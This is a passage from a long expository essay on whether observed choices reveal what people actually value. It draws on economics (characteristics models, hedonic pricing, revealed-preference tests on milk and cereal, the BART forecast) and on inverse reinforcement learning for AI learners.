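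This success is strong evidence for the value of a good prior but not for learning the level, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow only objects as goals. This restriction keeps the model from mistaking a place for the goal, but it would also keep the model from recognizing a shape whose goal really was a place. The model also had the advantage of reading positions directly instead of from images. Research on the benchmark has continued, and *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison of infants with video transformers by Hein and Diepold.

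### Does the prior decide everything?

Critics can object that the learner's conclusions merely repeat its prior. Xu and Tenenbaum concede that those conclusions depend heavily on the prior. If a learner gave every possible set of objects the same probability, the size principle would always favor the set containing only the examples seen so far, and the learner would never generalize. A useful prior has to exclude nearly every logically possible hypothesis.

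How much the prior matters depends on which hypotheses the evidence can distinguish. A second learner in the flats example might start with 10% on attachment, 60% on parks, 25% on quiet streets and 5% on sleep. At first, the original learner gives M a 70% chance of beating N, and the second gives it 38%. After the person picks M over N three times, these figures rise to 89% and 88%. But the learners still disagree about S and B, with the original giving S a 72% chance of beating B and the second giving it 56%. More choices between M and N would barely change this, because they can't distinguish a taste for quiet streets from a wish to sleep.

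The objection also applies to the other three views. A learner that considers only characteristics has in effect given every other level a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. A learner may also be able to estimate its prior from other people's choices. If most renters whose choices show whether they want quiet or parks turn out to want quiet, the learner can give quiet a higher prior probability for the next renter. This doesn't happen automatically, since the networks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark could have learned in a similar way but didn't.

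### Where should the list of levels stop?

Deciding which hypotheses belong on the list is harder. A person may want quiet for sleep, sleep for energy at work, and energy at work for a promotion. Each characteristic can also be read in several ways, since "quiet" could mean quiet at night or on weekdays. Other hypotheses are contrived, such as a preference for quiet flats until next Monday and noisy ones after that.

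The learner can assign probabilities to an endless list of hypotheses by giving the first ½, the next ¼, the next ⅛ and so on, so the total never exceeds one. But somebody has to choose the order, and the rules of probability don't determine whether "sleep" should come before "energy at work".

Leaving out the true hypothesis does more harm than including too many. Suppose the person cares only about morning light, but the learner considers only parks and quiet, with equal priors. The person chooses 20 times between a quiet flat and one beside a park, and the quiet flat has the better light in seven pairs out of ten. The person will pick the quiet flat about 13 times, and the learner will favor quiet, which the person doesn't care about, by about 530,000 to 1 (9⁶).

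Someone with a taste for quiet should have picked the quiet flat in about 18 of the 20 choices, so the actual count was a warning sign. A learner can use this by adding a "something else" hypothesis, which gives each option an even chance. With the same prior as the others, this hypothesis would be favored over the quiet one by about 37 to 1 after these choices. That would show that the learner's list of hypotheses was inadequate, and the learner could ask the person what was missing.

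The learner doesn't have to settle every question about levels to be useful. If valuing sleep and valuing energy at work would lead to the same choice of flat in every case it will face, it can leave open which of the two the person values.

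## Whether choices alone can identify the level

The Bayesian learner could separate a taste for quiet streets from a wish to sleep only because the person happened to choose between flats S and B. Other records may contain no such choice. For several settings, economists and AI researchers have worked out what an unlimited record of choices would reveal and what would still have to be assumed.

### Every taste for characteristics is also a taste for goods

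Polisson has a short proof that the goods model is the more general of the two. Take any utility v over characteristics. A basket of goods q contains the characteristics A′q, so we can define a utility for the basket itself:

u(q) = v(A′q)

The two numbers are equal for every basket, so a shopper who maximizes v makes the same purchases as one who maximizes u, whatever the prices.

Choices can refute a particular list of characteristics, as the purchase of drinks X and Z ruled out protein and calcium. But a list's consistency with the choices isn't enough to favor it over the goods model. The earlier odds of 180 to 1 for a taste for quiet came from Bayes' rule, which penalizes flexible hypotheses. Economists who run revealed-preference tests on purchases have to add a penalty themselves.

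A long enough list of characteristics is as flexible as the goods model. Suppose there are as many characteristics as goods, and no characteristic is a weighted sum of the others. Then A has an inverse, and we can work back from the characteristics to the basket. Any utility over baskets becomes a utility over characteristics:

v(z) = u((A′)⁻¹z)

For the three drinks, one more characteristic is enough to account for the puzzling mixture of X and Z. If only X contains vanilla, the amounts of protein, calcium and vanilla determine exactly how much of each drink the shopper bought, so the mixture fits a taste for the three characteristics.

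The same thing happens with the flats. If parks and quiet each add a fixed amount to utility, the four flats must satisfy

u(A) + u(B) = u(N) + u(M)

Suppose someone picks N over B three times in four, and M over B equally often. Parks and quiet are then worth about 1.1 each, so the odds of picking A over B should be 9 to 1. If the odds are actually 27 to 1, A has an extra 1.1 that the two features don't explain. We can repair the model by adding a third feature for "park and quiet together", but it can then fit any utilities for the four flats, because only differences in utility matter and four flats have only three independent differences.

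The extra 1.1 could equally reflect attachment to flat A, because A is the only one of the four flats with both a park and quiet. To find out, someone would have to offer the person another flat with both.

In general, n options need at most n − 1 independent features. *Demand for Differentiated Products, Discrete Choice Models, and the Characteristics Approach* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1989) shows that some markets need at least that many. If a rise in the price of any product increases demand for every other product, then explaining a market of n products by tastes for characteristics requires at least n − 1 characteristics.

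Suppose three drinks differ only in sweetness, and each buyer wants the one closest to their ideal sweetness. If the mild drink becomes slightly more expensive, some of its buyers switch to the medium one, but none switch to the sweet one. The mild and sweet drinks can compete directly only if the drinks also differ in a second way.

The logit model has this property, since buyers who give up one product spread out over all the others. Anderson and colleagues apply their method to the logit, and for a market of 100 cars their bound implies at least 99 characteristics. The logit's independent noise is therefore about as flexible as a separate characteristic for almost every product. For choices to be informative about the level, an analyst has to limit both the list of features and the noise.

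### Which new choices the old ones determine

Suppose the analyst has settled on a list of features and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them, w·x. The log-odds of picking option i over option j are then

w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Each recorded pair gives information only about the weighted sum of the differences between the two options' features. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the recorded feature differences, and let d be the feature difference between two options the person has never compared.

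If d is a weighted sum of recorded differences, the record determines the new choice. For example, if d = d₁ − d₂, then w·d = w·d₁ − w·d₂, and the analyst knows both terms.

If d is not such a sum, it has a nonzero part e at right angles to every recorded difference. Adding te to the weights, for any number t, leaves every recorded log-odds unchanged, because e·d₁, e·d₂ and the rest are all zero. But it changes the new log-odds by t(e·e), which can be any number. So the record is compatible with every probability between 0 and 1 for the new choice.

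In the flats example, A and B differ by (1, 1) in parks and quiet respectively. N and M differ by (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), so any number of choices between A and B left the preference between N and M undecided.

A learner can sometimes predict a choice without knowing any single weight. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a flat with parks and quiet over an otherwise identical flat with neither are 2.2, and the log-odds of choosing one with quiet and morning light over an otherwise identical flat with neither are 1.1. Subtracting gives log-odds of 1.1, or odds of 3 to 1, for a flat with only parks over one with only morning light. This prediction is correct whether the weight on quiet is 1.1 or 0.

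The same argument applies to the level of abstraction if we list the features from every level together. Suppose the list includes both quiet and sleep, and everyone in the record sleeps well in the quiet flats and badly in the noisy ones. The sleep column then always matches the quiet column. Flats S and B differ in sleep but not in quiet, so their difference is not a sum of recorded differences, and we can't predict the choice between them from the record.

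The list can also include an identity column for each flat, to allow for attachment to particular flats. The columns for two new flats are zero throughout the record, so the difference between those flats always has a part outside the record. A learner that allows attachments of any size therefore can't predict anything about new flats from choices alone, however many features it knows. It can generalize only if it assumes that attachments are absent or usually small.

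### How the fitting procedure settles the rest

When many sets of weights fit the choices equally well, a fitting program still has to return one. A common rule is to choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. For the choices of A over B, this means minimizing p² + q² subject to p + q = ln 9, which gives the same even split and 50% prediction as before.

Suppose the analyst scores a park as 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the data record the number of park gates nearby. The flats and the person are unchanged, but each unit of weight on parks now adds twice as much utility, so the program can fit the choices with less total weight by relying more on parks. It minimizes p² + q² subject to 2p + q = ln 9, which gives a weight of 0.88 on parks and 0.44 on quiet. A park therefore adds 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 to utility. The log-odds of N over M are 1.76 − 0.44 = 1.32, and the predicted probability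 of choosing N rises to 79%.

| Score for a park | Score for quiet | Chance of N over M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 2 | 21% |

Listing a feature twice has a similar effect. If every park in the data has a playground and the analyst enters playgrounds as a third feature, the program gives each of the three a weight of 0.73, and the chance of picking N over M becomes 68%.

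Analysts often rescale features so that each varies by the same amount in the data. This removes the effect of units, but it amounts to assuming that a typical difference in one feature matters as much as a typical difference in another. A different rule for choosing the weights would also change the answer. If a park is scored 2, minimizing the sum of the absolute weights puts all the weight on parks and predicts 90%.

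These rules act as a Bayesian prior, even when the analyst doesn't think of them that way. Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of the first inverse reinforcement learning methods selected the reward under which the expert's behavior beat every alternative by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a prior that favors rewards with few nonzero parts.

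### Why prices don't reveal whole preferences

When buyers choose from a whole range of characteristics, market prices can show how much each buyer values a little more of one, though this may not be enough to identify the level. Suppose a flat rated z for quiet rents for 10z² dollars a month more than the noisiest flat. The slope of the rent is 20z, so a renter who chooses z = 3 values a little more quiet at a rate of $60 a month per point.

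That could be because every point is worth $60 to this renter. Or the value of another point could fall as the flat gets quieter, following 120 − 20z, which is also 60 at z = 3. Either kind of renter would be content at 3. But if a landlord offers to raise the rating from 3 to 5, the improvement is worth $120 to the first renter and $80 to the second, because the second renter's value for another point falls from $60 to $20, an average of $40. If the extra rent is $100, the first should accept and the second should refuse.

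To recover the whole curve, Sherwin Rosen proposed a second stage, in which the analyst treats the slope of the rent at each renter's flat as a price, and regresses it on the quiet each renter chose and on things that shift demand, such as income. In 1982, Brown and Rosen (1982), in *On the Estimation of Structural Hedonic Price Models*, warned that this can go badly wrong. (The second author is Harvey Rosen.)

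Brown (1983) works through the problem in *Structural Estimation in Implicit Markets*. The analyst never observes the price of a point of quiet and has to calculate it from z. In this example the calculated price is exactly 20z, so the regression returns a coefficient of 20 on quiet, zero on income and a perfect fit. It would return the same numbers whatever renters wanted. The positive coefficient on quiet also suggests that people value another point of quiet more when they already have more of it, which is wrong for both renters above.

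Most analysts would be suspicious of a perfect fit, but a milder version of the problem is easier to miss. In 1978, Harrison and Rubinfeld estimated the demand for clean air from house prices. They calculated the logarithm of willingness to pay as a constant plus the logarithms of pollution and the median house price. Their regression then gave coefficients of 0.87 on the logarithm of pollution and 1.00 on the logarithm of income. Because house prices and income had a correlation of 0.82 in the data, Brown suspected that the regression had largely recovered their definition of willingness to pay.

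### What a second market or a bend in prices adds

Consider two populations of renters, and let Y be a household's monthly income in thousands of dollars and z a flat's quiet rating. Another point of quiet is always worth 20Y in the first population and 40Y − 20z in the second. With a rent slope of 20z, both populations choose z = Y, so a renter with $3,000 a month takes a flat rated 3 in either case. No amount of choice data from this town would distinguish the two populations.

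In a second town, where the slope is 30z, they behave differently:

| Value of another point of quiet | Choice when the slope is 20z | Choice when the slope is 30z | Choice at Y = 3 in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20Y | Y | 2Y/3 | 2.0 |
| 40Y − 20z | Y | 4Y/5 | 2.4 |

The comparison works if households with the same income have the same tastes in both towns. Brown shows that it fails if tastes vary between towns in the same way as prices. The analyst can't fully test for this, because allowing every taste coefficient to differ by town brings back the meaningless perfect fit.

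Brown argued that one market can sometimes be enough, although some economists had concluded that it never could be. Suppose, for example, that the rent slope in a town follows the curve 20z + 2z². Renters who choose z = 5 have an income of $7,500 a month in the first population and $6,250 in the second. If the analyst knows that the value of another point changes linearly with z, they can use the relation between income and choice to tell which population lives in the town.

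A third population, which values another point at 40Y − 20z − 2z², makes the same choices in this town as the first. Within one market, the analyst therefore has to assume that the value people place on another point curves less than its price does, and Brown shows that data from that market can't test this assumption.

Renters also differ in ways the analyst doesn't observe. Someone who is unusually sensitive to noise takes a quieter flat, and so faces a steeper rent. The calculated price and the amount of quiet both depend on that hidden sensitivity, so an ordinary regression can't isolate the effect of one on the other. In articles published in 1987, Dennis Epple and Timothy Bartik treated this selection by buyers as central to the problem. One remedy is to find something that changes the rents a household faces but is unrelated to its unobserved tastes.

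Opinion on single markets shifted again in the 2000s. *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models* (Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim, 2004) attributes the pessimism about single markets to arbitrary straight-line approximations. Prices in a hedonic market almost always curve, and the special economy in which straight lines would be exact is unappealing. The paper proves that, in all but exceptional cases, data from one market identify preferences in an additive model, where differences between buyers shift the value of quiet by the same amount at every level of quiet.

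An earlier version of the article describes the result more narrowly. In it, Ekeland and colleagues prove identification up to affine transformations, meaning that an unknown scale and starting point may remain. They prove full identification if the analyst also assumes a broad family of functional forms. An unknown scale can hide the difference between the first and third populations, because the rent slope minus the part of a point's value that depends on z is 20z + 2z² for the first and exactly double that for the third.

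*Identifying hedonic models* (Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim, 2002) argues that data from several markets are less useful, because they identify preferences only under implausible assumptions about why prices differ between markets. In the example of the two towns, quiet may cost more in the second town because its streets are busier, which would not affect tastes, or because people who hate noise have moved there.

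An analyst can recover more than a single point of each person's preferences, but only by assuming something about how tastes vary across people or places. Heckman, Matzkin and Nesheim, in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Nonadditive Hedonic Models*, relax the additive assumption and examine which parts of the model can still be identified with data from a single market. All of this work takes the characteristics as given. It concerns how much people value quiet, for example, and would give the same curve for someone who wants quiet itself and someone who wants quiet in order to sleep.

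### Choices that lead to other choices

The distinction between means and ends appears more clearly when a learner watches behavior over time. Economists study such behavior with dynamic discrete choice models, which extend the logit to people who look ahead. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward now plus the discounted value of everything that is likely to follow. If P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes the action, the logit formula gives

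ln [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

So behavior reveals differences in Q, as it revealed differences in utility for the flats. The learner then has to split each Q into present reward and future value. With three states and two actions in each, it has to find six rewards from only three log-odds.

Rawat and Rust point out that one reward function always fits. Give each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the future is worth nothing, then Q(s, a) = ln P(a|s). The value of being in a state, by the same formula as for the buses, is

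ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)) = ln Σ P(a|s) = ln 1 = 0

The solution is consistent because the future is indeed worth nothing under this reward. The reward reproduces any behavior perfectly, but it models the person as indifferent to everything that happens later.

It belongs to a large family of rewards that all produce the same behavior. Let g assign any number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight on rewards one period later. Then we can replace r with

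r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[g(s′)] − g(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what that state might be. The formula pays the person in advance for reaching a state with a high g, then takes the payment back when they leave it. Every route through the problem keeps its relative worth, so the person makes the same choices. Andrew Ng and colleagues studied this transformation in 1999 under the name potential-based reward shaping.

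To see what this implies for the level of abstraction, suppose a person chooses each evening between a quiet flat and a noisy one. The quiet flat leaves them rested the next day, and the noisy one leaves them tired. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The person might get a reward of 2.2 from choosing the quiet flat and none from being rested. Or they might get no reward from the flat itself and 2.44 from being rested the next day, which is worth 2.2 the evening before.

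| Reading | Reward for choosing the quiet flat | Reward for being rested | Chance of choosing it | Chance after soundproofing the noisy flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for quiet | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Wish to be rested | 0 | 2.44 | 90% | 50% |

Setting g to 2.44 for the rested state and zero elsewhere turns the second reward into the first. The two readings therefore belong to the same family, and no number of evenings like these can show which one is correct.

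Soundproofing separates them because it changes where an action leads without changing the action. If the person would now sleep equally well in either flat, someone who wants only rest becomes indifferent. Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, it shows that behavior identifies rewards up to a constant if the learner observes the same agent in two environments whose actions have sufficiently different consequences. (Some of the family's predictions for a new environment may still agree, so a learner doesn't always need this much.)

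### What economists assume to get one answer

Often nobody can run such an experiment. John Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, among others, showed that behavior alone can't determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. Economists usually choose the discount factor in advance and assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. In Miriam's case, they would assume she knows exactly how much the flu vaccine lowers her risk.

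The analyst then needs an assumption about the rewards. A common one is that the analyst knows the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this action an anchor action. The analyst can calculate Q for every action from the anchor's reward and the log-odds. Subtracting the discounted value of the future from each Q gives the remaining rewards.

Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read fiction in installments. As an anchor, they assumed that readers who give up on a story never return to it and that their reward is zero, a natural value for leaving for good. This fixes the value of the future, so the analyst can separate how much readers enjoy the current episode from how much they hope to enjoy later ones.

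The flats have no such natural figure. The person has nothing to choose in the rested state, so the analyst has to supply its reward. Setting it to zero leads to the conclusion that the person likes quiet, while setting it to 2.44 leads to the conclusion that they want to be rested. The anchor therefore determines what the analyst wanted to learn from the data. The model fits perfectly in both cases, so the analyst can't detect a wrong anchor from the fit.

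Sometimes it is reasonable to assume the reward and use behavior to learn about beliefs. A 2025 study of professional tennis players assumed that a server wants to win the game, which let it infer from the direction of each serve how players thought different serves would affect their chances. For most everyday choices, though, the person's goal is what needs to be inferred.

AI researchers face the same ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere always solves the inverse reinforcement learning problem that Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, because it makes every course of action equally good. Later methods assume that people choose noisily. This rules out the zero reward when the person clearly favors some actions, but it doesn't rule out the other rewards that fit the choices equally well. The popular maximum entropy method produces the same choice probabilities as the economists' model and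 needs similar assumptions to identify a single reward.

### Recovering what a population attends to

A more encouraging result comes from *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, February 2026), which studies when choices can reveal the mix of types in a population. In one application, a type is the set of characteristics a person pays attention to. Some people may attend only to parks, others only to quiet, and others to both.

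The analyst sees only the share of the population that picks each option. If m(t) is the proportion of people of type t, the share that picks option k is

share(k) = Σ m(t) P(k|t)

The analyst has to know in advance which of the probabilities P(k|t) are zero, for example that a vegan never picks the steak, but not the values of the others. The main theorem is that the mix is generically identifiable if and only if the analyst can assign each type a different option that people of that type might choose.

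No such assignment exists when flats A and B are the only ones on offer. If everyone likes what they attend to, people who attend to parks and people who attend to quiet can only pick A. Kops and colleagues show that when the assignment is impossible, no amount of data will recover the mix. This agrees with the earlier conclusion about confounded features.

A menu of three flats works better. Suppose one has the best park, one is the quietest, and the third is a compromise, second-best on both. People who attend only to parks choose the first, and people who attend only to quiet choose the second. People who attend to both might choose any of the three, so we can assume they choose the compromise, and the theorem applies.

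It promises less than it may seem to, however. The proof shows that the types' probabilities almost never overlap in a way that would let two mixes produce the same shares. That singles out one mix if the analyst knows the probabilities. If the analyst knows only which ones are zero, two different populations can still look the same:

| Parks only | Quiet only | Both | How people who attend to both choose | Shares of the three flats |
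|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | Compromise half the time, each other flat a quarter | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | Each flat a third of the time | 40%, 40%, 20% |

Observing each person choose from three menus like this one solves this problem. About 31% of the first population would take the flat with the best park all three times, compared with 22% of the second. People who attend only to parks make the same choice every time, while people who attend to both seldom do.

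Kops and colleagues prove that three occasions, but not two, are generically enough to recover both the mix and the probabilities, as long as the menus separate the types well enough. For each menu, take the largest number k such that the types in any group of k can each have a different option. With r types, these three numbers must add up to at least 2r + 2. Three types therefore need a total of 8, and three menus like the one above give 9.

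The theorem recovers the types without their names, so an analyst may learn that 30% of people behave in a certain way without learning which features they attend to. The options a type never chooses often identify those features. For example, a group that never takes the quietest flat or the compromise must be the one that cares only about parks. The analyst doesn't need to know whether people like or dislike a feature, because the framework allows for both.

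The three-occasion result also requires that each person's type stay the same and that their choices be otherwise unrelated. Kops and colleagues note that types can also represent one person's changing moods. In that case, the person would have to stay in the same mood for three choices and then change, and the analyst would need many such groups of three. A market researcher with a panel of shoppers can meet these conditions more easily than an assistant getting to know one user.

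In principle, the same method could recover the level of abstraction. The analyst would add one type for people who want sleep and another for people attached to flat A, then look for menus on which each might choose something different. Flat S would work for the type that wants sleep, and an exact double of A for the type attached to A. But the analyst has to think of each type beforehand and know what it would never choose.

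## How well characteristics predict human choices

Even where choices can't show which level is right, a reward attached to characteristics may predict choices well enough to be useful. Some economists have tested this by checking whether households' shopping records are consistent with tastes for a few characteristics. Others have forecast demand for something new and compared the forecast with what people did.

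### What a shopping record has to look like

Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, worked out which purchases are possible for someone who cares only about a known list of characteristics. Their test assumes no particular formula for utility. It searches for a shadow price for each characteristic in each month, which is the amount the shopper would pay for one more unit of that characteristic. The price of each good the shopper bought must equal the combined shadow prices of the characteristics in it. The price of each good the shopper didn't buy must be at least that much, because otherwise the shopper would have been better off buying some.

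The shopper who mixed drinks X and Z fails this test. X costs 7 and has 1 unit of protein and 2 of calcium, while Z costs 6 and has 2 of protein and 1 of calcium. Buying both at these prices is consistent only with valuing protein at 1.67 a unit and calcium at 2.67. Drink Y has one unit of each, so it should be worth 4.33 to this shopper, who did not buy it at a price of 4.

The choices must also be consistent over time. Suppose that in January the shopper could have bought February's protein and calcium for less than they spent, and that in February they could have bought January's for less than they spent. The two choices then imply contradictory preferences. The goods model imposes only this consistency requirement, and applies it to market prices and whole products.

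Blow and colleagues ran both tests on the milk purchases of 2,500 Danish households in 1999 and 2000. They described six types of milk by three characteristics: fat, organic production and "milkiness", meaning whatever all milk has in common. The records contain prices only for the milk a household bought. One version of the test allows the other prices to be anything, and a stricter version sets them to the median price that other households in the region paid that month.

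| Prices of milk not bought | Households that fit the goods model | Households that fit the characteristics model |
|---|---|---|
| Could be anything | 94% | 76% |
| Local median | 71% | 60% |

For 1,385 households, purchases varied enough to determine some shadow prices exactly. On average, these households valued the milkiness in a liter at 5.10 kroner, an extra centiliter of fat at 0.43 kroner and organic production at 0.99 kroner, though about one in six organic valuations was negative. The valuations of fat and organic production fell into three clusters, and 77% of households stayed in the same cluster throughout the period. This is some evidence of steady tastes, but the calculations could not include households that always bought the same milk.

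### Giving a theory credit for what it rules out

As the more general of the two, the goods model was certain to pass at least as many households. To make a fairer comparison, Polisson used a scoring rule that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991:

score = r − a

Here r is 1 if the household's purchases fit the theory and 0 if they don't, and a is the share of all possible purchases that would have fit. In one of Polisson's examples, 78.7% of the ways a shopper could have spent the same money fit the goods model, so a shopper who passes scores 0.213 and one who fails scores −0.787. A theory that allows everything always scores zero, because r and a are both 1.

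Polisson applied the rule to a year of milk purchases by 5,648 British couples with children. The households chose among whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk, and the characteristics were milkiness and fat. About 90% of households fit the goods model and 52% the characteristics model, using local median prices for milk they hadn't bought. The scores depend heavily on which purchases count as possible:

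| Purchases counted as possible | Goods model | Characteristics model | Advantage of characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amounts of all three milks | 0.900 − 0.857 = 0.043 | 0.520 − 0.000 = 0.520 | 0.477 |
| Whole pints of all three milks | 0.900 − 0.743 = 0.157 | 0.520 − 0.134 = 0.386 | 0.229 |
| Any amounts of the milks the household bought | 0.977 − 0.948 = 0.029 | 0.883 − 0.861 = 0.022 | −0.007 |

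The characteristics model does so well in the first row because it rules out almost every basket that contains all three milks. A pint of semi-skimmed has the same milkiness and fat as 0.44 pints of whole milk mixed with 0.56 pints of skimmed. A household that buys all three in one month therefore fits the model only if semi-skimmed costs the same as that mixture. With prices rounded to the nearest penny, as Polisson's were, this happens only when all three cost the same. Otherwise the model allows at most two types a month, and baskets with one or two types are a negligible share of the ways to divide the money among three.

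If only whole pints count, the number of possible baskets is finite, and the share that fits the characteristics model is no longer zero. But that share, and therefore the credit the model gets for a correct prediction, then depends on the size of the container. In an example with three drinks, the model allowed 13.5% of possible purchases when the shopper had to buy whole units and 4.2% when half units were available.

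The last row removes the credit for predicting that households buy few types. It considers only different amounts of the milks each household bought and lets the prices of the other milks be as high as necessary, which is why the pass rates are higher. The characteristics model's advantage disappears. The two models tie for 85% of households, the goods model does better for 9%, and the characteristics model does better for 6%. Polisson notes that −0.007 is a lower bound, because a stricter treatment of the missing prices could have ruled out more purchases under the characteristics model.

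Polisson concludes that the better fit came entirely from the smaller number of dimensions, so other theories that simplify the choice might have fit as well. A family that buys semi-skimmed milk every week out of habit counts as a success for the characteristics model in the first row, even if none of them has ever thought about fat.

This is real but limited evidence against the claim that fat and milkiness explain which milk people buy. The characteristics model correctly predicts that people buy few types, but the last row doesn't reflect that success. The last comparison was also very lenient. About 95% of the possible purchases would have fit the goods model and 86% the characteristics model, so the data were unlikely to separate the two models.

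Some households may also fail because of how milk is described. Whole and semi-skimmed cost about 31 pence a pint and skimmed about 32. At those prices, a household that buys whole and skimmed but no semi-skimmed fails the stricter test, because it could have got the same milkiness and fat for less by buying some semi-skimmed. A couple would fail if one liked whole milk and the other skimmed. Blow and colleagues point out that full-fat milk may have its own taste, in which case semi-skimmed isn't a mixture of the other two and the list needs another characteristic.

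### Would a longer list help?

Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, ran similar tests on breakfast cereal with 23 characteristics, including sugar, sodium, fiber, chocolate flavor and the main brands. A characteristics model with unchanging tastes fit 52.4% of 2,282 households in two American towns, and the corresponding goods model fit 92.6%.

Most of the failures came from the prices. Two boxes of cereal with nearly the same ingredients may sell for different amounts because one is on promotion, and no set of shadow prices can explain why a household bought both. The model with 23 characteristics often failed to fit households' choices exactly, but the failures were usually small. In most periods, changing the prices by less than a dollar in total (the square root of the sum of squared changes) would have made the choices fit, while the average household spent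 about $22 on cereal per period.

The goods model's high pass rate is weak evidence in its favor. The model requires no relation between the prices of different cereals, and the typical household bought only two products per period, so its choices had few chances to violate the model. The households that failed the characteristics test tended to be those that bought the most. Households at the 75th percentile of spending were about 25 percentage points less likely to pass than those at the 25th.

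### The value of a milk nobody has bought

Analysts would also like to know what a new product would be worth to a household. Andersen, Blow and colleagues (2003), in *A nonparametric characteristics model of the demand for milk*, raise this question about "mini-milk", a Danish milk with 0.5% fat that arrived near the end of their data. If a household buys both skimmed milk (0.1% fat) at 5.09 kroner a liter and semi-skimmed (1.5% fat) at 5.34, and cares only about fat and milkiness, then mini-milk is worth 5.16 kroner a liter to it, because mini-milk is equivalent to a mixture of five parts skimmed to two parts semi-skimmed.

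The calculation works because mini-milk lies between two familiar products. The same calculation would assign an equal value to buttermilk, which also has 0.5% fat but tastes quite different. An analyst who had only seen purchases of ordinary milk could not estimate how much buyers value that taste.

An earlier version of Polisson's paper found that, in some cases, the characteristics model also gave tighter bounds on how a household's milk purchases would respond to a price change.

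### Forecasting a railway before it opened

The best-known forecast of this kind concerns BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Daniel McFadden's team surveyed commuters before trains were running and again in 1975. McFadden (2002) reports in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was for BART to carry 15% of trips to work. The team's logit model predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

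Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, explains how the team could forecast the use of BART, a form of transport that none of the commuters had used. They first estimated a model from the choices of 771 workers, who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to one. The model gave weights for cost, time in the vehicle, walking, waiting and several other features. They then described BART by the same features, since they knew its fares and could calculate the times.

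The model also needed a number for everything it didn't measure, such as comfort and safety. For this they treated BART as a kind of bus. Walking to BART got the same number as walking to a bus, and driving to BART the same as driving to a bus. The full forecast was much less accurate than the famous one:

| How commuters reached BART | Predicted share of work trips | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
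| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Total | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Train then removed the option of walking to BART from the model and dropped the four people in the sample who had chosen it. The forecast for BART became 6.3%, against an actual 6.2%. The figures for cars, carpools and buses also match McFadden's to the first decimal place. McFadden's well-known comparison therefore seems to omit the least accurate part of the forecast, which the researchers could only have identified after BART opened. The full forecast of 12.3% was closer to the official 15% than to the outcome.

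McFadden acknowledges that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Train investigated why the logit model overpredicted public transport use by 37%. One possible cause was the red bus problem, in which a logit model predicts too many customers for an option that resembles existing ones. But two models without that weakness still overpredicted total public transport use, by 35% and 22%.

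A second possible explanation was that people mind a minute's walk to a station more than a minute's walk to a bus stop, but models estimated after BART opened showed no significant difference. They did show that walking to BART had some further disadvantage that none of the measured features captured. Errors in the data explained some of the rest, because the computer simulation underestimated the distance to bus stops.

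So the weights on time still seem to have applied after a new kind of transport arrived, but the number borrowed from buses did not. McCarthy (1982) reached a compatible result with other data from before and after the opening. The weights from the earlier period still applied, and a model updated to allow for BART's presence was generally accurate. This suggests that a learner can reuse people's tastes, but the update requires seeing how people respond to the new option.

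Tests like this are still rare. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (2024), which used a new metro line in Amsterdam as a test, notes that researchers seldom validate travel demand models at all.

### What a new minivan was worth to its buyers

Amil Petrin's *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (2002) studied how much buyers gained from another new product, the minivan, which Chrysler launched for the 1984 model year. Models estimated from total sales produced very large gains, mainly because of the random term that made the repainted buses look like a gain for commuters.

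A simple logit shows how large the effect can be. If a share s of people choose a new product, the average gain per buyer is

−ln(1 − s) / s

With a share of 1%, this is about 1.005 units of utility. The formula contains nothing about the product, so the gain is the same for a radical invention and a copy of something already on sale. In the flats example, where $100 of rent is worth 0.5 units, people who took the new flat would appear to gain an average of about $200 a month.

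Petrin addressed this by adding information about who bought which vehicles, such as the size of their families. If large families buy minivans far more often than single people do, the model can attribute more of the minivan's appeal to features that large families want, and less to chance. The estimated benefit then fell sharply. Both sets of estimates came from the same sales, so a good fit to past demand is weak evidence of why people wanted the product.

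### New menus and closed hospitals

In other cases the options stay the same, but which of them a person can choose from changes. Boston made a large change of this kind when it redrew the lists of public schools to which each family could apply. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi estimated choice models from families' earlier applications and recorded the models' forecasts before the new lists took effect. They report the results in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2021).

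Pathak and Shi's results were mixed at first, because a simple rule of thumb did as well as the choice models in one of the two grades they studied. Much of the error came from a separate forecast of which families would apply. When Pathak and Shi gave the models the actual applicants, the choice models predicted both families' school choices and the outcomes the city cared about better than the rule of thumb did. Families' tastes for features of schools had carried over to the new menus reasonably well, but forecasting demand also requires predicting correctly who will be choosing.

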